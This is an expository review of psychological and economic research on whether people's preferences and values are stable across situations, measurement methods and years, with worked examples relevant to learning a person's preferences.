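A person's regularity in one habit barely predicted their regularity in another, with an average correlation of about 0.04. But a separate model fitted to each person, using the other ratings as predictors, explained about 75 per cent of the variation in the typical participant's regularity.

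That high figure describes answers given in the same hour, and the models were not tested on later behaviour. Some of the questions also overlap. Participants reported both how often they did something when it was possible and how often they did it in the same situations, so a high correlation between the answers is unsurprising. They were also mostly unaware of which factors went with their own regularity, so a learner can't rely on people to report their own rules.

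### People choose many of their situations

In an experiment, the researcher decides who meets which situation, but elsewhere people largely decide for themselves. Rauthmann and Sherman describe six ways people influence their situations: they interpret them, stay in them, provoke them without meaning to, choose them, change them and create new ones.

Such choices can mislead an observer about the effect of a situation. Suppose Ann eats with friends after a good week at work and alone when money is short. She tips 24 per cent with friends and 8 per cent alone, so an observer might attribute the whole 16-point gap to her friends' presence. But perhaps having money adds 6 points and friends add only 10. The observer could discover this if her friends cancelled after a good week and Ann, eating alone, tipped 14 per cent. Situations that a person did not choose are therefore especially informative.

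People's choices also limit what a learner can observe. In a second study, Rauthmann and Sherman had 60 students wear cameras for a day and record each new situation. Assistants rated the situations on eight characteristics, including duty, sociability and threat. The profiles of a single student's situations correlated at 0.79 on average. Some of that similarity is common to everybody, since most situations are mildly sociable and few involve threats. But a learner that watches someone for a day will see only a narrow range of situations. When Rauthmann and Sherman compared two of the students, they warned that the apparent differences might be spurious, because the students had been in different situations.

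The situations a person chooses are also evidence of what they want. If Max avoids the other children whenever he can, we learn something about his preferences even if nobody sees how he behaves among them. This evidence is ambiguous, though, because people can choose only from the situations open to them. Someone who never goes to concerts may dislike music or live far from a concert hall.

A change that people did not choose, such as the closure of a workplace, would help to separate their rules from their choices, but it might also change the people. Beck and Jackson, in *Idiographic personality coherence*, say that new surroundings may alter personality, because surroundings have lasting effects on it. They also say that people in a new environment may rely on the habits they already have, because there is no established way to behave there.

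### What a learner would have to estimate

An observer needs to estimate one number to learn Ann's average tip, but one for each kind of situation to learn her rule. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether friends are present and whether money is short, produce 1,024 kinds of situation. If each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount, the observer needs only 11 numbers. If pairs of features can also have joint effects, it needs 56, about as many as the reports Beck and Jackson had from each person.

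A learner can get by with fewer observations if it starts from what is usual and adjusts for the individual. When it knows the general average, Ann's own average and the usual effect of eating alone, it can predict her solitary tip from those and then move part of the way towards what it has seen her do. The best fraction to move, after n solitary dinners, is

interaction / (interaction + error / n)

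where each word again stands for a variance. In the previous section's invented example, the interaction was 30 and the error 50. Ann's average and the usual effect of eating alone predict a tip of 12 per cent. If she leaves 8 per cent once, the learner should move 0.375 of the way and expect 10.5 per cent next time. If her tips average 8 per cent over five solitary dinners, it should move three-quarters of the way and expect 9 per cent. The method therefore treats an odd tip mostly as chance at first and increasingly as part of her rule if it recurs.

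The learner also has to find out which features Ann responds to, and the formula doesn't help with that. The features that matter to most people are a sensible starting point, but the studies of individual prediction suggest they won't suit everyone. Some models of preference handle this by letting the weight on each consideration vary with the context.

Even a learner that knew Ann's rule completely could not tell whether she wants her friends' good opinion or thinks the waiter has earned more. To find out, it would have to see her at a large table of people whose opinion she doesn't care about, and she may never choose to eat at one.

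## Are preferences about risk, time and fairness stable across tasks and years?

An economist can try to measure how Ann feels about risk by offering her and other people a choice between $10 for certain and a coin toss for $25, or by asking them all how willing they are to take risks. If Ann has a lasting preference about risk, the two methods should roughly agree on where she ranks among those people (convergent validity), and each should give her a similar rank a year later (temporal stability).

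Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, checked whether risk preferances are stable over time and whether different measures of them agree. They gathered 33 long-running surveys with 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of risk preference. Some measures ask how willing people are to take risks, in general or in a part of life such as driving. Others ask how often people do risky things, such as drinking alcohol. The rest are choice tasks, in which people pick between lotteries or, in one game, pump up a simulated balloon and earn more with each pump until it bursts.

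To separate random error from real change, they fitted a curve to the correlations between people's scores on one occasion and a later one:

correlation after t years = reliability × (1 − c × (1 − s^t))

Here c is the share of the reliable differences between people that comes from changeable influences, and s is how stable those influences are from one year to the next. With no delay, the correlation equals the reliability. As the delay grows, it falls towards reliability × (1 − c), the part due to lasting differences between people.

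The estimated reliability was 0.61 for stated willingness to take risks, 0.60 for reported frequency of risky acts and 0.25 for choice tasks. About three-quarters of the differences between people on a typical choice task are therefore random error. Bagaïni and colleagues also reanalysed data on personality, self-esteem, life satisfaction and mood, and found all four more reliable than the choice tasks.

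The reliable part changed over time to a similar degree for all three kinds of measure. If c were 0.5 and s were 0.8, for example, every measure would keep about two-thirds of its initial correlation after five years. Stated willingness would drop from 0.61 to 0.40, and a choice task would drop by less, from 0.25 to 0.17, only because its initial correlation was lower.

The average for risky acts covers a wide range, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethically risky behaviour. Bagaïni and colleagues note that these reports also reflect addiction and opportunity. For example, people without cars can't drive dangerously. A learner that treated every steady habit as a steady preference would conclude that someone who has been trying to quit smoking for ten years wants to smoke.

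### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Across all pairs of measures, the average correlation was only 0.17. Noise must explain some of this, because random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them. If the errors are independent,

observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

Even if stated willingness and choice tasks measured exactly the same preference, their correlation could not exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, √(0.61 × 0.25), or 0.39. The observed correlation was 0.15. Dividing it by 0.39 gives an estimate of 0.38 for the correlation between the underlying quantities. The table shows the correlation for each pair of methods, corrected in the same way.

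| Methods compared | Observed correlation | Ceiling | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two statements of willingness | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Two reports of risky acts | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Two choice tasks | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Willingness and choice task | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Willingness and risky acts | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Risky acts and choice task | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.05 |

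Noise cannot explain the low correlations in the last two rows. Even after correction for noise, how often people do risky things is almost unrelated to how they choose between lotteries. Stated willingness to take risks and choices in tasks do seem related, but a correlation of 0.38 means that each accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation in the other.

The corrected correlation of 0.80 between two choice tasks is the least trustworthy figure in the table. It suggests that the tasks mostly capture one thing, very noisily, which would be encouraging for learning from choices. But the reliability of choice tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.34, which would put the corrected correlation anywhere from 0.59 to 1.18, and a correlation can't exceed 1. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017)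 followed earlier advice to rely on such corrections only when both measures have a reliability of at least 0.7, which none of the three kinds of measure reaches on average.

Bagaïni and colleagues also checked whether more reliable measures agreed better with each other. Reliability explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in agreement between pairs of measures, compared with 11 per cent for whether the two concerned the same part of life and 7.5 per cent for whether they used the same method. This is compatible with reliability setting a ceiling on agreement. Reports of risky acts are fairly reliable but hardly correlate with the other methods, so making them more reliable would not improve their agreement much.

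### One appetite for risk, or several?

The surveys in the meta-analysis mostly used a few measures each. Frey and colleagues instead gave 39 measures to the same 1,507 adults, aged 20 to 36, in day-long sessions in Basel and Berlin. Six months later, 109 of them repeated the whole set.

The average correlation between choice tasks was 0.08, compared with 0.20 between questions about willingness to take risks. People who took more risk in the balloon task, for example, were hardly more likely than others to choose the risky lottery. Choice tasks correlated with the questions at 0.06. When the researchers ranked everyone on each choice task and averaged each person's ranks, the averages were almost what random ranking would have produced.

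Even so, Frey and colleagues found a general factor, a single score per person that captures what many of the measures have in common, and seven narrower factors for areas such as health, money, recreation and traffic. Together the eight factors explained 31 per cent of the variation in the measures, and the general factor alone explained 19 per cent. People's general scores correlated at 0.85 with their scores six months later, so this part of risk preference looks as stable as a personality trait. But the general score came almost entirely from what people reported about themselves, and it explained little or none of the variation in the choice tasks.

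People may have a general appetite for risk that choice tasks measure poorly, or each task may prompt its own way of choosing. Frey and colleagues suggest that tasks may call for different strategies, and that people may form a preference on the spot from whatever cues a task provides. For example, a player might work out average payoffs when lotteries appear in a list, but in the balloon task stop pumping at whatever number felt safe last time.

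Both can be true, and the figures allow a rough estimate of how much each contributes. Different choice tasks correlated at 0.08, while the same task six months later correlated at 0.46 on average. If we treat tasks as situations, about 8 per cent of the variation reflects a person's general leaning, 38 per cent their lasting response to a particular task, and 54 per cent error or change. For the questions, which had a retest correlation of 0.68, the shares are about 20, 48 and 32 per cent. The exact shares are unreliable because they average over very different measures and the retest sample was small. But in both cases, people's lasting responses to particular measures account for more than twice as much variation as their general leanings.

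The same figures make the 0.80 in the table doubtful, because dividing 0.08 by 0.46 gives a corrected correlation of only about 0.17 between choice tasks. The choice tasks in the meta-analysis were mostly financial, while those in Basel and Berlin included card games and a test of reactions to traffic. The only narrow factor that Frey and colleagues found among choice tasks connected several kinds of lottery. Choice tasks probably measure something in common mainly when they are similar.

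### Insurance and pensions

Laboratory tasks involve small sums and unfamiliar rules, so people might be more consistent when they choose with their own money. Insurance choices can test this. Suppose a household can pay $30 more a year to lower its deductible, the part of each claim that it pays itself, from $500 to $250. If it has a 5 per cent chance of making a claim each year, the lower deductible saves it $12.50 a year on average. A household that pays the $30 gives up an average of $17.50 a year for security, and an economist can use that to estimate how risk-averse it is.

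In *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011) made this kind of calculation for the deductibles households chose in car and home insurance. They assumed that households judge their chances of a claim correctly and maximize expected utility, meaning the value of each outcome weighted by its probability. A household with a stable attitude to risk should then show the same degree of risk aversion in every choice. They rejected this hypothesis, and many households appeared more risk averse about their homes than about their cars.

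A household that overestimates its chance of a burglary would look more risk averse when insuring its home, even if its attitude to risk never changed. In *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012) argue that any test of complete consistency therefore also tests assumptions about people's beliefs about risk. They asked only whether people who take more risk than their colleagues in one choice also do so in others.

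The data came from 12,752 American employees of Alcoa, an aluminium producer. In 2004 the company introduced new benefits, so most employees had to make new choices. They chose levels of health, prescription drug, dental, and short-term and long-term disability insurance, and decided how much of their pension contributions to put in the safest funds. Within each choice, the options differed almost only in financial risk, so they are easy to rank by risk. The correlation between choices averaged 0.19 across the fifteen pairs, but it varied widely from pair to pair.

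| Choices compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Short-term and long-term disability insurance | 0.59 |
| Health and prescription drug insurance | 0.40 |
| Health and dental insurance | 0.24 |
| Health and short-term disability insurance | 0.23 |
| Health insurance and pension investments | 0.06 |
| Long-term disability insurance and pension investments | 0.03 |

Sicker employees have reason to buy more of several kinds of insurance, whatever they think about risk. Einav and colleagues therefore controlled for employees' predicted and actual claims, which barely lowered the correlations between their insurance choices. A person's other insurance choices also predicted a given choice about four times as well as a detailed set of demographic facts did. For example, knowing someone's dental plan would help predict their health plan more than knowing their age, sex and salary.

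How the company presented the options may account for part of this consistency. Employees made all five insurance choices on one worksheet, in the same few weeks. Someone who ticked the fullest cover on every line would look consistently cautious, even if they only wanted to finish the form. Pension investments, which employees could change at any time, hardly correlated with any of the choices on the worksheet. The correlation between health insurance and pension investments was higher among the best-paid employees (0.07) than among the worst-paid (0.03). Better-paid employees may have preferences that apply more broadly across choices, or they may make fewer mistakes acting on them.

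Einav and colleagues also estimated that a single level of risk aversion per person could explain all six choices for about 30 per cent of employees. This is a lenient standard, because they allowed the overall level to differ between kinds of choice. Some of this consistency would also arise by chance, because most employees chose the safest option in each kind of insurance. If the five insurance choices had been unrelated, about 11 per cent of employees would still have picked the safest option in all five.

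The size of the stakes also appears to matter. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018), in *Different Contexts*, compared households' deductibles on three kinds of property insurance with their limits on two kinds of liability insurance, which cover much larger losses. Households kept roughly the same rank in risk aversion across choices with similar stakes, but not across choices with very different ones. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to explain this. A learner that had seen how a family insures its car might therefore predict poorly how the family would insure against a lawsuit.

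### Patience and generosity

Economists measure patience by asking people to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. The choices show how steeply people discount a delayed reward. For example, someone who values $80 today and $100 in a year equally discounts the later sum by a fifth.

Patience is more stable than risk preference in choice tasks. *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans* reports correlations of 0.52 to 0.59 between people's patience at three points in time. The first and third measurements correlated about as strongly as consecutive ones. *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research*, a review, describes money-based patience tasks as about as reliable as personality traits, even after a year. So the low reliability of risk tasks does not extend to all choice tasks.

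A stable measure of preferences can still apply to only a narrow range of decisions. *Measuring time and risk preferences* tested choice tasks for patience and risk and found them highly reliable. People's results matched what they said about their financial decisions but were largely unrelated to their decisions in other important areas.

Chuang and Schechter (2015), in *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*, reviewed studies that repeated such experiments after a few days to six years. In comparisons with at least 100 people, correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.55 for risk and from 0.09 to 0.68 for patience. They were not noticeably lower after longer gaps. The true correlations may be lower than the published ones, because researchers are less likely to write up results that show no stability, and journals are less likely to accept them.

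There is much less evidence about fairness and generosity. Researchers usually study them with games in which players divide money, trust a stranger with it or pay into a common fund. In the review, only one study of such games had more than 100 participants. It followed 196 people in Vietnam for six years, and their contributions to a common fund correlated over time at 0.12 to 0.28. Small studies of German students found correlations from −0.15 to 0.69, too wide a range to support any conclusion.

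Chuang and Schechter added their own study of households in rural Paraguay, which they visited in 2002, 2007, 2009 and 2010. People's answers to survey questions about social preferences were very stable. Their generosity and patience in experiments were only weakly stable, and their choices about risk in one year were unrelated to their choices in another. The researchers found no consistent sign that theft, illness or lost income affected people's choices in the experiments.

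Confusion is a likelier explanation. Half of the participants had five years of schooling or less, and Chuang and Schechter suspect that the games were much harder to understand than the questions. The games also changed somewhat from visit to visit, which would lower the correlations even among people who understood them. A learner that saw only the games would have mistaken these people's errors for preferences, or concluded that they had no preferences.

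### Answers or choices?

In these studies, people's choices are much less reliable evidence of their attitudes to risk than their answers to questions. Many economists distrust answers because, as Frey and colleagues summarize this view, "talk is cheap", while a bad choice costs money when the stakes are real. Value learning often starts from a similar idea, since inverse reinforcement learning works from what people do. But applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the correlations from Basel and Berlin implies that a learner would need about 46 different choice tasks to measure a person's general attitude to risk with a reliability of 0.8, and only about 16 different questions. Repeating one task 46 times would not work, because the learner would mostly find out how the person behaves in that task.

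People can describe themselves consistently but inaccurately. Someone may call themselves adventurous for decades without doing anything adventurous, and that self-image would make their answers to different questions agree. Frey and colleagues reply with evidence about impulsivity, a neighbouring trait. People's self-descriptions correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by people who knew them, while choice tasks correlated with those descriptions at only about 0.1. This makes it hard to dismiss the answers as self-deception, although friends may have based their opinions partly on what the person told them.

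More than one set of questions gives stable results. Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos (2021), in *Intertemporal stability of survey‐based measures of risk and time preferences*, surveyed people three times between 2013 and 2015 and found that six measures were stable for individuals as well as on average. There is still little evidence about which measures predict important outcomes. Bagaïni and colleagues call for studies that compare measures of risk preference with records of outcomes such as hospital visits, share portfolios and arrests.

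Until such studies exist, the safest evidence about a decision comes from similar decisions. If an assistant had to invest Ann's pension, it could ask her about investment risk and look at her past investments. Her choice of health insurance involved real money, but in the Alcoa data such choices were almost unrelated to how people invested.

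## Do people have a preference before they are asked for it?

An assistant that asks Ann how much risk she wants in her pension assumes that she already has a preference. She does have one for some questions, such as whether she would like tea or coffee. But she may never have thought about pension risk, in which case her answer has to come from something other than an existing preference.

Researchers have three main models of where answers come from. In the retrieval model, a person looks up a stored preference and reports it with some random error. In the sampling model, people carry a mixture of thoughts about an issue and answer from whichever come to mind. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) proposed this model for opinion polls. In the third model, the method of asking helps to create the answer. Psychologists call the result a constructed preference,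 and *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviewed the evidence for it.

| Model | Same question again | New wording, same options | New method, such as a price instead of a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Same answer, apart from random slips | No systematic change | Same ranking, apart from random slips |
| Sampling | Answers vary around a lasting leaning | Answers shift towards what the wording brings to mind, mostly among people with mixed feelings | Ranking changes if the method brings other thoughts to mind |
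| Construction | Often the same answer, because the method is the same | Answers shift if the wording suggests another way to decide | Ranking can reverse, in a predictable direction |

Repeating a question is the weakest of these tests, since each model can account for both steady and unsteady answers.

### Asking the same question again

In January and June 1980, interviewers asked the same Americans whether the United States should try hard to get along with Russia, and whether the government should provide fewer services. Zaller and Feldman report that about half gave the same answer both times, compared with the 30 per cent or so expected by chance.

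The political scientist Philip Converse had attributed such instability in 1964 to what he called non-attitudes. He argued that many people have no meaningful opinion on an issue but politely pick an option anyway, almost at random. His critics defended the retrieval model. They thought most people have stable attitudes, but vague questions measure them badly.

Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder (2008) supported the critics by averaging each person's answers to many questions in one broad area, such as the government's role in the economy. The averages became steadily more stable as the researchers added questions, and could approach the stability of party loyalty. That would be hard to explain if most people had answered at random, because an average of coin tosses does not predict the next set of tosses. But someone can lean towards a smaller government for decades without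 having an opinion on a particular farm subsidy.

The sampling model also predicts that a person's answers will have a stable average. Suppose Ann has a fixed set of thoughts about public spending, and four-fifths of them favour more of it. If she answers each interview from one thought drawn at random, she will give the same answer in two interviews 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If she draws five and goes with the majority, this rises to 89 per cent.

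Zaller and Feldman looked for conflicting thoughts in a 1987 survey of 457 people, who were interviewed in May, and 360 of them again in June. Some said what came to mind about an issue before they answered the question, and roughly three-quarters of this group showed some sign of conflict. On whether the government should guarantee jobs, 88 per cent of those whose remarks all supported the same side gave the same answer in both months, compared with 63 per cent of those whose remarks were evenly divided, though there were only 16 people in the evenly divided group.

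In May, a teacher in the survey wanted more public spending because of a crisis in education. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. Neither interview contained any sign of doubt, so a learner that spoke to the teacher once would have recorded a firm opinion. This was typical of the survey. Conflict across the two interviews predicted whether a person's answer would change, but conflict within one interview hardly did.

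Some changes in people's answers last, and Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) separated these from temporary ones using data from people who answered the same questions three times, at two-year intervals. If people have settled dispositions and their answers only fluctuate, the first answer should predict the third as well as the second does. The second should be the better predictor if people update their views and keep the new ones. Across 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour, the results were closer to the pattern expected from settled dispositions, and most change was temporary. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, in public behaviour and on prominent issues.

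This helps a learner that can wait and ask again, but it doesn't show that people store their answers. They could produce the same pattern by forming an answer each time from a stable mixture of thoughts.

### Choosing and pricing

Changing how people are asked is a harder test of whether they already have a preference. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. People first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw each bet alone and put a price on it.

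If both answers came from one stored ranking, people would put the higher price on the bet they had chosen. Many didn't.

| Participants and method | After choosing the safer bet, priced the riskier one higher | After choosing the riskier bet, priced the safer one higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary bets, selling prices | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, imaginary bets, buying prices | 51% | 27% |
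| 14 students, real bets, selling prices | 56% | 11% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether random slips could produce these figures. They supposed that a share p of the stored rankings favour the safer bet, and that people sometimes misreport their ranking when choosing and when pricing. The value of p(1 − p) calculated from the results was between 0.27 and 0.32 in the three experiments. It cannot exceed 0.25, so this version of the retrieval model fails. A version in which people make larger errors when pricing bets with big prizes might fit the results, but those errors would not be random slips.

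The reversals can also be very consistent. One student in the Lichtenstein and Slovic experiment with real bets chose the safer bet all three times he saw the pair. He also priced the riskier bet higher all three times, at 500, 650 and 550 points, against 400 for the safer one. A learner would infer a firm preference from either his choices or his prices alone, but the two preferences would conflict.

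Such a person could lose points indefinitely. An experimenter could sell him the riskier bet for 550 points, swap it for the safer bet, which he prefers, and buy the safer bet back for 400. He would then have no bet and 150 fewer points, and the experimenter could start again. The researchers interviewed 11 of the 14 students about their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing how they could lose points this way. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected their true feelings.

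Lichtenstein and Slovic think people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not by enough. A choice has no such starting point, so the chance of winning counts for more. Later experiments that Slovic reviews support this account. When the prizes were things like cinema passes, which are harder to convert into a price, reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent. Reversals also occur when no risk is involved. When people were offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74 per cent chose the earlier payment, but 75 per cent put a higher price on the later one.

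The same thing happens with choices that involve people's values. In a study of road safety, 67 per cent of people chose a programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life over a cheaper one that saved fewer. Other people saw the same two programmes with one number missing, and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally good. Their answers implied that only 4 per cent would have chosen the one that saved more lives. An AI system that learned from the choices would conclude that people put lives well ahead of money, while one that learned from the filled-in numbers would conclude almost the opposite. Neither method is obviously the correct one.

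The economists David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) tried to eliminate the reversals. They listed thirteen possible flaws in the psychologists' experiments, including that the experimenters were psychologists. They ran their own experiments with special incentives and economists in charge, but the reversals remained.

### Frames, extra options and anchors

Sometimes changing the wording of a choice is enough to change what most people prefer. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one group, 72 per cent preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The other group read the same programmes described in terms of deaths, and only 22 per cent preferred the certain death of 400 people to a one-in-three chance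 that nobody would die.

The disease framing effect is one of the better replicated findings in psychology, though the original study overstated its size. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) repeated the study with 36 samples and more than 6,000 people, and found a standardized difference of 0.60, about half the original 1.13. If the two options are about equally popular overall, that is a gap of roughly 29 percentage points between the two framings, instead of 50. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) found a larger effect than usual among 88,181 people in 47 countries early in the pandemic, and its size varied considerably between countries. Gaines failed to reproduce the effect with a modified story during the pandemic, while other replications from the same period succeeded.

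Some critics suspect that the two descriptions don't mean quite the same thing. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be, which would make the certain option better than saving exactly 200. The research blog Data Colada tested this objection with more precise wording, and the effect remained.

Each person in these experiments saw only one version, so nobody knows who would have switched. A gap of 29 points means the wording changes the choice of at least 29 per cent of people. As many as 71 per cent might have chosen the same programme under either description, perhaps because they had a stored preference about such gambles. An effect that appears in nearly every sample can therefore be absent in most people. A learner that knows how a frame shifts choices may also be able to correct for it.

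Question order affects political answers in a similar way. During the Cold War, 37 per cent of Americans were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States. When interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, the figure was 73 per cent, presumably because the first question brought fairness to mind. Klein and colleagues found a smaller effect, about 15 points, with modern examples such as North Korea. Zaller and Feldman report another set of experiments in which order shifted answers by an average of 19 points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue they considered important, and not at all among others. The sampling model predicts this difference, but for people whose thoughts all favour the same answer, retrieval would be just as good a description.

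An extra option that hardly anyone wants can also change a choice. Suppose Ann is choosing between a hotel rated 9 out of 10 for $150 and one rated 7 for $100. A website adds a third, rated 8.5 for $160. It is worse than the first hotel in both respects, but it has a better rating than the second. If Ann had a stored ranking, she might choose the new hotel or keep her original choice, but adding it could not make her switch from the second hotel to the first. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto (1982) added such options to choices between cars, restaurants and other products. On average, the share of people choosing the option that was better than the added one in both respects rose by about nine percentage points.

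This effect is more fragile than framing. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin (2014) produced it when they described products with numbers, as in the hotel example, but it usually disappeared when people saw pictures or tasted the products. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that it appears only when people notice that one option is plainly worse than another and don't already have a strong preference. If so, the effect indicates that a person had no firm preference beforehand.

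Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) found that an arbitrary number can influence how much people will pay. They showed business students six products, including wines and a cordless keyboard, and asked whether they would pay a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Those with above-average digits offered between 57 and 107 per cent more than the others, depending on the product. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better wine. They seemed to know which product they preferred but not what either was worth in dollars.

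Klein and colleagues found that these starting numbers, called anchors, had very large effects on guesses about facts such as the height of Mount Everest. The evidence that anchors affect the prices people give is much weaker. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) repeated the experiment with ordinary goods and found very weak effects, and none for simple lotteries. The original study therefore doesn't establish that the prices people give usually depend on the last number they saw.

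### Does experience uncover a preference?

Plott, who had failed to eliminate the reversals, later proposed that people have consistent preferences but need to discover them. In his view, a person's first answers to an unfamiliar question are impulsive, but with practice, feedback and something at stake, the answers come to reflect an underlying preference and the anomalies disappear.

Some experiments fit this view well. Slovic reports that two teams eventually eliminated preference reversals, in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and were harshly penalised for inconsistency. A smaller change was enough in one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems. Faced with two separate decisions about money, 73 per cent of people picked a combination that gave a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. When another group saw the combinations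 already added up, everyone preferred a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750. Both groups clearly wanted more money rather than less before anyone asked, but the first group had not done the sums.

Experience alone is not enough, though. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1973). In one typical pair, both bets were worth nine chips on average, but 87 per cent of the gamblers who chose the safer bet asked a higher price for the other. These gamblers had presumably made many bets, but they had little practice at pricing them because casinos don't ask customers to sell bets.

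Consistency after practice does not prove that people had the preference all along. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (2003) found that people in repeated auctions tended to move their bids towards the prices they had just seen, so they may have formed their preferences during the auctions. Punishing inconsistency raises the same doubt, since people can avoid the punishment by changing their prices to match their choices or their choices to match their prices.

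To find out whether people discover their preferences through practice or construct them, an experimenter would have to give similar people different kinds of practice. If they gave the same answers whichever sensible training they received, discovery would be the better explanation. If their answers depended on the training, there would be no single preference for a learner to uncover.

### When a stored answer is likely

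Slovic argues that people construct their preferences when options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, surgical treatments and changes to the environment. He doesn't make this claim about familiar preferences, such as liking coffee. Zaller and Feldman similarly expect steadier answers on "doorstep issues", which most people think about routinely because they are close to everyday life. Zaller later accepted that the model had left out some attitudes that are hard to shape.

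Retrieval is therefore a fair model when someone has faced nearly the same concrete question many times and lived with the results, but a poor one when the question is new or abstract, or asks for an unfamiliar kind of answer. The form of the answer matters as much as the subject, as the casino gamblers show. Someone may know they prefer clean air to a faster computer and still have no idea how many dollars the difference is worth. Developers who train AI models on people's ratings also face this problem, because raters often judge a kind of text they have never judged before.

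Ann has tipped hundreds of times, so what she leaves when she eats with friends is probably close to a stored answer. If the assistant asked how much extra tax she would pay to raise waiters' wages in her city, she would also give a figure, perhaps without hesitation. But that figure might have been half as large if the assistant had asked about her rent first, so the assistant should not assume she had decided on it before the conversation.

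## Do value surveys find lasting values, and do they measure the same thing in every country?

Ann may never have thought about a narrow question like taxes for waiters. Value surveys ask about broad standards, such as how much it matters to her to be safe or to help the people around her. She has had her whole life to form a view on these, so her answers may be steadier. But the questions are also abstract, so she is less likely to have an answer ready.

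### Ten values in a circle

The review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (2026) found that researchers use Schwartz's theory more than any other model of values. The original theory arranges ten basic values in a circle, with values closer together if a person can more easily pursue both. Universalism (concern for all people and for nature) is next to benevolence (concern for people one is close to). The circle continues through conformity and tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction, then returns to universalism.

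Values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle conflict with each other. Someone who wants new experiences sometimes has to give up order and certainty, and someone who puts their own success first sometimes has to neglect other people. Schwartz writes that people everywhere experience both conflicts.

The circle also predicts a pattern in survey answers. Researchers correlate people's ratings of each pair of values, then draw a map that places highly correlated values close together. If the theory is right, the values should appear on the map in the predicted order. They usually do, but not everywhere. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012) combined 318 studies and sorted the countries into eight clusters. Two clusters, including one made up of Eastern European surveys, clearly didn't fit the circle.

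The most common questionnaires describe people and ask respondents how similar each person is to them. A recent version, used in Russia in *Domains of Everyday Creativity and Personal Values*, has 57 descriptions, three for each of 19 narrower values, and a scale from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Researchers infer what Ann values from the people she says she resembles. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that a Chinese translation measured all 19 values consistently among 9,590 people.

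Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers usually centre the scores by subtracting each person's average from their ratings. Suppose Ann rates benevolence 6, security 5 and power 4, while Ben rates them 4, 3 and 2. Ann's average is 5 and Ben's is 3, so both have centred scores of +1, 0 and −1, which means they have the same priorities.

Centred scores are useful when an assistant needs to learn which values Ann would give up for others. But they can't distinguish someone who cares deeply about everything from someone who cares little about anything. They also always add up to zero, so a person's score for tradition can fall just because another value has become more important to them.

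### The same person, years later

Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed a national sample of 3,962 people in New Zealand, aged 25 to 75, for three years. How much people prioritized each value relative to other people was highly stable. The exception was women's conservation values, such as security and tradition, whose stability peaked at age 50 and then declined.

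In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (2016), Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times, at four-year intervals. The correlation between people's scores for a value and their scores four years later averaged 0.69 over the first interval and 0.77 over the second.

Random error explains much of why these correlations fall below 1. In an earlier study, people's scores correlated at only 0.66 to 0.88 after two weeks, when their values had presumably hardly changed. If the scores in the eight-year study have a reliability of 0.77, the middle of that range, the correlations without random error would be about 0.90 for the first gap and 1 for the second. This estimate is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that adults' ranks on these values change very little in four years.

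Adolescents' values change more. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, correlations over three years ranged from 0.30 for valuing freedom to act independently to 0.56 for valuing obedience to rules. Each adolescent's whole list of values correlated with their own later list at 0.66 on average.

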